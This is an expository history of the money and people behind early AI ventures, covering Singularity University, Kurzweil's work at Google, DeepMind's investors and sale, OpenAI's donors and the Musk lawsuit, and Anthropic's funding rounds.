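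Kurzweil's reply to Joy also applies to this campaign, since a worldwide ban would need close surveillance and some people would try to evade it. MIRI's researchers answer that AI is easier to police than biology. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and large data centres are hard to hide. In 2025 they drafted a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed.

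Better algorithms would steadily weaken such a limit. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models, after four years the same limit would allow performance that today takes 64 times as much computation. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient algorithms. This restriction goes well beyond the narrow limits Kurzweil was willing to accept and comes close to Joy's proposal that people stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

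## Singularity University, Google and DeepMind

Kurzweil took a job at Google in December 2012, the month Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit. Google had supported the university since its launch. Just over a year after hiring Kurzweil, the company bought DeepMind, a London start-up whose founders had met their first investor through the Summit. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, helped set up the university, hired Kurzweil, and persuaded DeepMind's founders to sell.

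### A university without degrees

Scientific American's *Singularity University* traces the idea for the university to Peter Diamandis, a space entrepreneur who ran the X Prize competitions and had been reading Kurzweil's 2005 book. Diamandis, Kurzweil and several others founded it in September 2008. According to GPS Daily's *NASA Ames Becomes Home To Newly Launched Singularity University* (2009), the founders included Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, which leased the university its premises. NASA was therefore more a landlord than a donor, though its name must have helped the university. In Huffington Post's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), Diamandis lists Google and the investment firm ePlanet Ventures as corporate founders, along with a dozen individuals.

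It isn't clear how much Google gave Singularity University at first. Digital Trends reported $1 million at the launch, but *The New York Times* wrote in June 2010 that the company had given more than $250,000. Both could be right if Google paid in instalments.

The main course lasted nine weeks and cost $25,000. Students spent three weeks on ten fields, including AI, nanotechnology, energy and law, then three weeks on one of them and three on a project. The projects were meant to apply fast-improving technology to problems such as poverty and disease. Students received a certificate because the university has never had the accreditation needed to award degrees. It also offered three-day courses for chief executives and ten-day courses for managers.

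These shorter courses became the main business. In 2012 the founders began turning the charity into a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. Google later gave $1.5 million a year to support the summer course, but in February 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that the university had lost this funding. The article also described allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination.

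Nail (2018), then chief executive, replied in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* that many of the accusations concerned the earlier organisation and people who no longer worked there. He said Google had reduced its support only after the company decided to postpone and redesign the summer course, and that 14 employees lost their jobs because of the postponement, not because of Google. His account changes the order of events, but the course still wasn't running and Google was paying less for it. New investors, including Boeing, put in $32 million that month, but Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* quotes a Bloomberg report from November 2019 that Nail was leaving and the company planned more job cuts.

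In early 2021, Diamandis led a mostly maskless event in Santa Monica for a group the company owned, violating a local stay-at-home order. *MIT Technology Review* reported that COVID-19 spread among the people there.

Singularity University, now called Singularity, charges $15,900 for a five-day course in Mountain View, not including the hotel. The course takes up to 120 people, and the next one starts in May 2027. It costs about eight times as much per day as the 2009 summer course, or roughly five times as much after inflation, though the customers are now executives instead of graduate students. The opening session explains why people who expect linear change miss exponential change, the same argument that Kurzweil used to open his 2001 essay. Only one of the advertised sessions deals directly with living longer and merging with machines.

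Most of the rest is about using technology in business. TechSmart (2026) reports that the South African branch has extended its executive programme to 12 months because companies are experimenting widely with AI but putting much less of it to lasting use. The company, which was built on Kurzweil's curves, now sells help with the same problem that Max More raised as an objection to Kurzweil in 2002.

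Former students started companies such as Getaround, which lets people rent out their cars, and Matternet, which makes delivery drones. None of the leading AI developers came out of the university, and it paid for hardly any AI research. It mainly spread Kurzweil's argument among managers, and more than 15,000 people have taken the executive programme.

### Kurzweil's job at Google

According to Robert Hof's 2013 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Kurzweil met Page in July 2012 to discuss *How to Create a Mind*, which Page had read in draft, and a company Kurzweil hoped to start to build a machine on the book's principles. Page said he could try to give him access to Google's data and computers, but that this would be very difficult to do for an independent company. He suggested that Kurzweil, who was 64 and had only ever worked for his own companies, join Google instead.

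Page had an ordinary business reason to hire Kurzweil, who had spent decades building machines that read text and recognised speech. Page wanted software that understood language, because a search engine that matches words can find pages that mention a subject but can't easily determine whether they answer the question. Kurzweil told the *Observer* in 2014 that his job description was a single sentence about bringing natural language understanding to Google. Page had long been interested in AI, and said in 2000 that it would be the ultimate version of Google. The founding of Calico in 2013 suggests that he was also sympathetic to Kurzweil's other interests.

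Kurzweil's group built a faster version of Smart Reply, the feature that suggests short answers to an email. Other Google researchers had released the first version in 2015, using a neural network that wrote each suggestion word by word. In 2017 Matthew Henderson, Kurzweil and their colleagues described a method that produced equally good suggestions with a small fraction of the computation. Their networks turned each email and each possible reply into a list of numbers. The system scored each pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and the researchers trained the networks so that emails and suitable replies scored highly. The system could prepare the lists for millions of possible replies in advance, so when an email arrived it only had to convert that message and search for the best match.

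The group applied the same idea to longer texts. Talk to Books, released in 2018, let people type a question and get relevant sentences from more than 100,000 books, even if those sentences shared no keywords with the question. The group also published the Universal Sentence Encoder, a tool other programmers could use to turn sentences into lists of numbers.

This work was useful but not central to Google's progress in AI. Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, started in 2011, before Kurzweil arrived. In 2012 it used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in unlabelled stills from YouTube videos. In 2013 Google bought a three-person company from Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto researcher whose students had just greatly improved image recognition. Eight Google researchers outside Kurzweil's group introduced the transformer, the design behind today's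 language models, in 2017. The more accurate version of the Universal Sentence Encoder used this design. Google's language models would very probably have arrived at about the same time without Kurzweil.

### Three founders with different aims

Kurzweil had more influence on DeepMind, though indirectly. Shane Legg, who co-founded it in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had shaped his expectations about AI. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, a year earlier than Kurzweil's date. He also called AI his "number one risk for this century". He said the chance of human extinction if it went badly might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

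Legg already knew the people around the Singularity Institute. Around 2000 he had worked in New York for Ben Goertzel, later the institute's director of research, and he afterwards suggested "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as a book title. The institute's Canadian branch gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). But he wasn't a follower of Yudkowsky, and in 2008 he had criticised Yudkowsky's plan to solve friendliness first.

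In the thesis, Legg developed a definition of intelligence that he had worked out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. An agent is intelligent if it does well in many different environments:

intelligence of an agent = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × V.

V is the reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The weight 2^(−K) makes simple environments count more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Nobody can calculate the sum, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The definition still implies that a machine that plays many games passably may be more intelligent than one that plays chess perfectly and can do nothing else.

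Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and games designer whose first company, Elixir Studios, had closed in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London and found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also have trouble imagining new experiences. He met Legg at the university in 2009. Hassabis wanted to understand the universe and thought building a general intelligence was the best way to do it. He planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. This plan is as ambitious as Kurzweil's proposals, but it doesn't depend on a smooth curve of progress or on people merging with machines.

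Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's younger brother, had no technical training. He had left Oxford at 19, helped found a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and later worked on conflict resolution and on human rights policy for the mayor of London. He cared most about using AI soon in areas like healthcare. Of the three, only Legg had a substantial earlier connection to the singularity movement.

### One minute with Peter Thiel

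Ordinary investors had little interest in DeepMind because it had no product and no plan to make one. According to an article quoted in *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), few venture capitalists would consider investing in it in 2010. The founders therefore looked for someone very rich who already took AGI seriously. Legg told Cade Metz, for the book *Genius Makers* (2021), that they needed somebody crazy enough to fund an AGI company.

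Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that August. According to MIRI's listing, Hassabis's talk was about combining neuroscience with machine learning as a new route to AGI, and Legg's was about universal measures of intelligence. Legg also sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel.

Accounts of how Hassabis and Legg reached Peter Thiel differ in emphasis. Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for his biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). In Hassabis's version, he had about one minute with Thiel at Thiel's house. He had read that Thiel played chess as a boy, so instead of mentioning his business plan, he said that chess is such a good game because of the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move in completely different ways. Thiel hadn't thought of this and invited him back. *Book Review*,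 a summary of Mallaby's account, adds that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. This is compatible with Hassabis's chess story, which doesn't explain how he came to meet Thiel.

Thiel still had reservations about DeepMind's location. Hassabis, quoted in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, recalls that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought of Silicon Valley as almost "mythical". Thiel wanted the company to move there, but the founders persuaded him that London had plenty of talented scientists and fewer companies competing for them.

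### Three rounds of investment

DeepMind raised money three times before Google bought it. In the table, the dates and pound amounts come from the shareholder table in *Two great recent startup stories*, and the dollar amounts come from Mallaby.

| Round | Date | Total | Known investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | February 2011 | £2 million | Thiel, £1.4 million |
| Second | December 2011 to February 2012 | £15 million | Jaan Tallinn and others |
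| Third | 2013 | £25 million, or just over $25 million | Horizons Ventures, $13.6 million; Founders Fund, $9.2 million; Tallinn |

Thiel invested £1.4 million, about 70% of the first round. Accounts of Mallaby's book convert this to $1.85 million, but it was worth about $2.2 million at the exchange rate of early 2011.

The disagreement about the third round is larger, because £25 million was worth nearly $40 million in 2013. The dollar figure, just over $25 million, is probably right, because Mallaby puts the total raised before the sale at more than $50 million. The first two rounds come to about $27 million, so the dollar figure gives a total of about $52 million, while £25 million would give about $66 million.

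Tallinn, the Skype engineer who also supported the Singularity Institute, has corrected claims that he invested in DeepMind from the start. His fund joined only the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Elon Musk also invested, after meeting Hassabis in 2012.

These investors had different motives. Thiel took the singularity seriously, but he also liked to bet against the consensus. According to Shortform (2026), Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, championed DeepMind when most people considered AI a dead end. Nosek joined DeepMind's board. Musk said on television in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on a technology he thought could be dangerous, not to make money. Tallinn has similarly said that he bought into AI companies so that he could argue for safety from the inside as a shareholder. Solina Chau, who ran Horizons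 Ventures for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, was more interested in the science than most investors were and had no obvious connection to the movement.

DeepMind's best-documented rejection came from its main backer, Founders Fund. DeepMind hoped to raise $65 million in its third round, with the fund putting in the largest share, but the partners decided not to lead. *Book review*, another account of the biography, dates Thiel's loss of interest to late 2012, by which time he found the company too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012. It does sound odd, though deep learning had just had a major success in image recognition. The partners also worried that DeepMind had no revenue and didn't want any. A venture fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years, which doesn't suit a company planning decades of research.

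Suleyman turned to Chau, who had wanted to invest more than the $2.5 million DeepMind had originally offered her. Horizons therefore provided more than half of the third round. Founders Fund still contributed $9.2 million, but DeepMind got less than half of what it had wanted.

By the time of the sale, Founders Fund was the largest shareholder. Pulse, citing the company's official filing, reports that the fund held 4,490,487 of 16,406,358 shares, or 27%. Hassabis held 21%, Suleyman 5%, Legg 4.5% and Musk 3%. The three founders together held about 31%, more than the fund, contrary to the article. The founders also kept a majority on the board, according to DeepMind.

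### What the money paid for

By 2013 DeepMind had about fifty researchers. A team led by Volodymyr Mnih, who had studied under Hinton, had trained a neural network to play seven old Atari games using only the pixels on the screen and the score. The network estimated how many points each possible move would eventually bring. After a move, the program adjusted that estimate towards the points it had just won plus its estimate of what it could win from there.

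Training neural networks this way had often been unstable, partly because successive moments in a game look almost the same. A network that learns from them in order keeps overwriting what it learned before. DeepMind's program stored its experiences in a large memory and learned from a random sample of them. It beat all previous methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three.

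Many earlier programs had played one game well, but their designers had usually built knowledge of the game into them. Mnih's team used the same network design and settings for all seven games, which applied Legg's definition on a small scale. The program was still far from general intelligence, because it had to be trained separately for each game and did badly at games that required planning far ahead. But it gave buyers a working result to examine in addition to a mission statement.

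### Google, Facebook and the price

Page made his case to Hassabis in 2013, during a walk at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley. He argued that Hassabis could spend most of his career building a company with enough computers to reach AGI, or use the computers Google already had. This was a good argument to make to Hassabis, who disliked raising money. Musk, who distrusted Page's views on AI, tried to raise money with Nosek to buy DeepMind instead, but they never made a formal offer.

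Facebook was a more serious rival. Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg and deliberately moved the conversation from AI to virtual reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg seemed equally excited by all three, and Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg didn't understand why AI mattered more. Hassabis later said that Facebook had offered more money than Google. According to Mallaby, Facebook's price per share was lower than Google's, but it offered the founders large bonuses. Its offer may therefore have been better for the founders and worse for their investors.

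Suleyman handled much of the bargaining, and he discussed research budgets and independence before price. Google's negotiator proposed about $10 million for each of 30 to 40 key researchers, or $300 million to $400 million in total. The founders answered that the company was worth nearly twice as much, a claim that was easier to make because Facebook was also interested. Zuckerberg has since joked that Hassabis used him to get a better deal.

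Google announced its purchase of DeepMind on 26 January 2014. Early reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. Mallaby gives $650 million, which agrees with the £400 million in *Two great recent startup stories* at the exchange rate of the time. Founders Fund's share was worth about $178 million at that price. Even if Thiel and the fund had paid for the whole second round, they would have invested about $35 million, so they made at least five times their money in three years.

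### The safety conditions

The founders insisted on three conditions:

- an ethics and safety board with authority over how Google used DeepMind's technology;
- a ban on military uses;
- control over their own research, with headquarters staying in London.

Very few technology companies had asked for such terms before, but Google accepted them. DeepMind stayed in London and chose its own research for years, but Google kept its other promises poorly.

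The ethics board met once, in 2015, at the offices of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk attended, and by the end of the year he had helped start OpenAI, a direct competitor to DeepMind. Google never published a list of the board's members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence from Google. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of both. He gained a lot of power inside Google, but the new group also had to build Google's commercial models.

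The military ban weakened more slowly. In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, but it kept selling cloud computing to armed forces. *TIME* reported that about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to protect national security.

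Hassabis has since concluded that safety isn't really about governance structures, because a board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis. DeepMind's experience supports him only in part. This board had no public members, no regular meetings and, as far as anyone outside knows, no legal power to stop anything. Its failure is good evidence against that kind of board, but we can't infer from it how a board with a vote and a budget would have behaved. Hassabis also gave up the founders' strongest source of influence when they sold the company, which was their ability to refuse to hand over what they built.

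### How much the early investors mattered

The early investors paid for only a small part of what made DeepMind famous. According to Pulse, the company lost £54.3 million in 2015 alone, of which £44.3 million went on staff. This was more than its investors had put in during its three years of fundraising. Google covered this loss and later ones, and in 2019 it wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Google therefore funded both AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024.

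Timing is the better argument for the investors' importance. If Thiel had said no in 2010, Hassabis might well have found money after deep learning's success in late 2012. But by then Google and Facebook were competing for the same researchers, and Google paid $44 million for Hinton's three-person company. A new start-up with £2 million would have struggled to hire anyone. Thiel's money gave DeepMind about two years to hire AI researchers while they were still fairly cheap, and Google later bought the team it had assembled.

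AI as a whole is less likely to have looked very different without DeepMind. Mnih learned his methods at Canadian universities, largely at public expense, and other researchers would probably have combined deep learning with trial-and-error learning within a few years. Google was already investing heavily in neural networks, but without DeepMind it would have had less of a lead in game-playing and biology, and perhaps no research group that openly aimed at AGI so early.

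The investors most worried about AI had little say in DeepMind's sale to Google. Musk and Tallinn together held about 4% of the shares, and Musk strongly opposed the sale but couldn't prevent it.

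## OpenAI and Anthropic

Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn couldn't stop Google from buying DeepMind, but both later funded competitors. Musk was the largest early donor to OpenAI, a non-profit he co-founded in December 2015. Tallinn led the first investment in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Both men acted largely out of fear of AI. Within a few years, companies that sell computing had put in far more money than either of them.

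### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk's distrust of Google had a lot to do with his friend Larry Page. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, heard them argue at a party in the Napa Valley and described the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that these minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page called him "speciesist", meaning that he looked down on life forms merely because they were made of silicon.

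Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party, while *The New York Times* placed it at his 2015 one. Musk and Page may well have argued more than once. Page doesn't seem to have given his version publicly, and Tegmark's institute received $10 million from Musk in 2015, so the accounts mostly come from Musk's side.

If those accounts are right, Page went further than Kurzweil, who wants people to become part of the new intelligence. Page was closer to Hans Moravec, who expected machines to take over and didn't much mind. Musk also expected superhuman machines but wanted humans to survive their arrival. People who believed in something like the singularity could therefore disagree about whether human survival mattered, which was the most important question to Musk.

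### Altman's warning and the founding emails

Sam Altman posted a two-part essay, *Machine intelligence*, in early 2015, while he was running Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Like Yudkowsky, he thought such a machine could wipe people out without being evil. He recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and asked governments to regulate the technology. The most hopeful future he could describe was some version of a merger between humans and machines.

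Altman thanked several people for reading drafts of the essay, including Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser, then director of MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The ideas in it were largely theirs and Bostrom's, but Altman drew a different practical conclusion than MIRI did. In May he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first.

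The plan took shape in emails that became evidence in Musk's lawsuit. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes one from June 2015, in which Altman proposed a lab that would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He thought the future would be safest if many people held this power. Five people would govern the technology: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all." In October Altman suggested a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous.

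Musk first suggested calling OpenAI "Freemind", which he contrasted with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He offered data from Tesla's cars and as much of his own time as would be useful. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief". In The Verge's summary of the emails, the founders discuss safety, control, pay and, above all, Google, and nobody mentions longer lives or merging with machines.

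The plan had a tension from the start, because a lab that shares its discoveries with everyone also shares them with careless people. Demis Hassabis made this objection in January 2016, calling the enthusiasm for open-source AI "actually very dangerous". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the lab should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He thought sharing everything was the right short-term strategy for recruiting researchers, and Musk agreed.

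### The billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI announced at its launch that nine backers had committed $1 billion: Altman, Musk, Peter Thiel, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Amazon's cloud business, the Indian company Infosys, and YC Research. It said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

Musk proposed the figure. OpenAI (2024) published an email in which he said that the $100 million Altman and Brockman had planned to raise would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever the others didn't provide. He had also told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent", which suggests that the figure was meant to help with recruiting.

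The private budget was about a tenth of the public figure. In February 2016 Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, Altman was to contribute $10 million a year, and other donors $5 million a year, for a total of $105 million. OpenAI's tax returns show revenue of around $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017, nearly all of it gifts. In 2018 it raised just under $50 million, half of its target for that year, according to Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*. The three years together come to about $96 million, close to the private budget but far short of the public pledge.

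OpenAI (2025) said in a court motion that it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, or 13% of the pledge. The table lists the known donors, and its last row is what remains after subtracting their contributions.

| Donor | Known gifts, 2016–2020 | How they paid |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | about $38 million | quarterly gifts, then mostly office rent |
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million | three yearly payments from 2017 |
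| Sam Altman | $3.8 million | a start-up loan that he forgave |
| Reid Hoffman | at least $1 million | through his foundation |
| Peter Thiel | none made public | |
| Everyone else, and unidentified gifts | about $60 million | |

The size of Musk's donations to OpenAI took years to establish. Fortune (2023) quotes his claim that he had given about $100 million. Two months later he told CNBC the total was about $50 million, and The Tribune reports that only about $15 million could then be firmly traced to him through public filings. He later testified under oath that he had given $38 million, which Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes as quarterly donations and rent payments. About $31 million of this came in the first two years.

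Gifts to OpenAI were hard to trace because much of the money passed through other charities. Musk paid into donor-advised funds, which take legal ownership of a gift and then usually pass it on as the donor suggests. He also gave through a charity connected with Y Combinator while OpenAI waited for its own tax-exempt status. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had legally never given it any cash, which may be correct, but nobody disputes that the money was originally his.

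Musk also pointed out in court that he had contributed more than money. Techyes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026) quotes him on the value of his reputation and on choosing the lab's name. This is fair, since he helped persuade the first researchers to join and got the lab one of Nvidia's first AI supercomputers. But he had promised up to $1 billion and paid less than 4% of it.

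Hoffman played a larger part than his row suggests. He covered salaries when Musk stopped paying in 2017, and the major donors in 2018 included his foundation, Gabe Newell of the games company Valve, Moskovitz's foundation, Amazon's cloud business and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Thiel's name gave the launch some credibility, but no payment from him seems to have become public. He may have given through an intermediary or not at all.

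Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist foundation, joined OpenAI's backers later with $30 million, the largest known commitment after Musk's. It expected most of the benefit to come from its influence on the lab, and Karnofsky took a seat on the board. The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI.

### Why gifts weren't enough

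While training an AI system to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's researchers noticed that a general learning method kept improving as they gave it more computing power. OpenAI (2025) says in its counterclaims against Musk that this convinced the founders they would need billions of dollars a year. The founders had reached a version of Kurzweil's bet on hardware through experiment. By August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever feared that a data centre alone would cost $100 million.

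Musk and the other three founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, which could offer investors a return, but they disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control of the board. According to OpenAI, he said he needed $80 billion to build a self-sustaining colony on Mars. One draft gave him 51.2% of the shares and the other three founders about 11% each.

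Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the point of OpenAI was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he was asking for a structure in which he could become the dictator. This was the earlier objection to Hassabis, now applied to Musk, and it would apply to anyone else who controlled such a system. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk cut off his regular donations and then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. When the others refused, he left the board in February 2018.

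Some donors would have preferred OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. According to a message among the exhibits, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give substantially more if the founders dropped it. But even several more grants of $30 million would have made little difference. Musk, who had left because he thought OpenAI couldn't compete, wrote in December 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

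OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the non-profit, and in July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, over seven times what all donors gave in five years. The investment came with a deal to supply OpenAI with computing power, which it badly needed, since GPT-3 in 2020 took more than 17,000 times as much as GPT-1 had in 2018. Altman told Musk that year that Microsoft still looked like the best way to get billions "with the least compromise". By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, or almost a hundred times what donors gave.

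### How the lawsuit ended

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had funded, and Microsoft of helping them. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May a jury of nine decided after two hours that he had filed too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day.

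OpenAI argued that the three-year time limit had started running by 2019, when it set up the for-profit subsidiary. According to the Daily Journal, Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete, or that he at least didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. He is right that nobody ruled on whether OpenAI broke its promises. But the emails hurt his case outside court, because they show him saying in 2016 that the non-profit structure might have been "the wrong move" and seeking control of a for-profit a year later.

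The non-profit still exists, and its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion by the valuation OpenAI gives in *The truth Elon left out*, roughly a thousand times what donors had given. That money can do a great deal of good, but the donors had also paid for an organisation that did not need to make money, and that part of the plan lasted about three years.

### Anthropic's first two rounds

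Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. He has since said that the group believed more strongly than others did that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them larger wouldn't by itself make them safe. They founded Anthropic to act on both beliefs. It was a company from the start, so its backers bought shares instead of donating.

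In May 2021 Anthropic raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn. Other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation with links to effective altruism. By 2023 Tallinn was less sure that investing in AI companies was a good way to make them safer. He told the news site Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that another company building powerful AI was also "proliferation".

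Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the much larger second round in April 2022, and his companies provided about $500 million of the $580 million. Tallinn and the foundation invested again. Bankman-Fried was the best-known effective altruist in business. He had gone into finance to give away what he earned, and his charitable fund listed the dangers of advanced AI among its main concerns. Amodei has said that Bankman-Fried seemed to care about AI safety, but that there were enough warning signs to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares.

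FTX collapsed seven months later. Bankman-Fried's motive for investing in Anthropic may have been sincere, but in 2023 a jury convicted him of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers. In 2024, FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the shares, the largest early stake bought by an effective altruist, for about $1.3 billion to help repay those customers. The buyers were ordinary investors, including an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi and the trading firm Jane Street.

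### How Amazon and Google came to dominate

Anthropic's first two rounds raised a total of $704 million. Google bought a stake for about $300 million around the end of 2022, and in May 2023 the venture firm Spark Capital led a round of $450 million. By then, a little over two years after Anthropic began, commercial investors had put in more than the first two rounds raised.

| Date | Main investor | Amount |
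|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $124 million |
| April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried | $580 million |
| 2022–2025 | Google | about $3 billion |
| May 2023 | Spark Capital | $450 million |
| 2023–2024 | Amazon | $8 billion |
| March 2025 | Lightspeed | $3.5 billion |
| September 2025 | ICONIQ | $13 billion |
| February 2026 | GIC and Coatue | $30 billion |

The first two rounds make up about 1.2% of the money in the table, but their investors got far more of the company for each dollar than later ones did, because they bought when it was worth very little. February's investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

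Amazon and Google had a business reason to invest in Anthropic that didn't depend on their views about superintelligence. Both rent out computers and design their own AI chips, and Anthropic needed enormous amounts of computing. Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider and agreed to train models on Amazon's chips, so Amazon got some of its investment back as sales. Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI had worked similarly.

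Neither company gained formal control. Court documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes and no seat on the board. A large customer or supplier can still have influence without a vote. For example, an AI company that depends on one firm's data centres can't easily ignore what that firm wants.

### Three beliefs that don't always go together

Transhumanism, concern about AI risk and effective altruism are separate beliefs, and many of these early backers held only one or two of them, although people often describe the backers as a single group.

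Thiel had funded research on ageing and signed up for cryonics, but he is not an effective altruist and came to despise much of the movement's caution about AI. Moskovitz gave through an effective altruist foundation concerned about AI, and he has shown little public interest in merging with machines or living for centuries. Tallinn funded AI companies because he feared AI. Bankman-Fried cared about AI risk as part of effective altruism, whose followers try to compare all causes by how much good they do.

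Musk is harder to classify. He fears AI, but he shares some of the transhumanists' aims and has founded a company to connect brains to computers. In 2022 he called the philosopher William MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Yet Musk has never tried to give in the way effective altruists recommend, and in the argument with Page he was defending humans as they are. Altman is also interested in brain interfaces and has put a lot of money into longevity, but he isn't an effective altruist either.

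The Amodeis were closer to effective altruism than Anthropic now suggests. Dario was an early signatory of a pledge to give 10% of his income to effective charities, and had advised Open Philanthropy. In 2025 Daniela told *Wired* that she didn't identify with the term, which she thought was "a bit outdated". People can distance themselves from a label and keep most of the ideas, as Karnofsky's later move to Anthropic perhaps illustrates. But these ties don't make the company transhumanist. In 2015 Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Altman were all concerned that AI might kill everyone.

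Microsoft, Amazon and most of the later investors could invest without holding any of the three beliefs. They only had to think that AI would make money, or that missing out on it would be worse than losing their investment.

### What Altman and Amodei promise

The founders' essays are much closer to Kurzweil than the founding emails were. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman described a slow takeoff and merger and gave a timetable. He wrote that agents that could do real intellectual work had arrived in 2025, systems that find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the physical world might follow in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 bear out his forecast for that year well.

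Altman also thought AI was already helping to build better AI, which he called a "larval" form of self-improvement. He expected progress to be quite different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or in a month. His plan for reaching superintelligence safely is first to solve the problem of making AI pursue what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that power doesn't become too concentrated. Altman doesn't explain in the essay how to do the first step, which MIRI worked on for twenty years before giving up.

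Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is more careful. He avoids the term AGI and describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He expected it to compress the biological progress of 50 to 100 years into five to ten.

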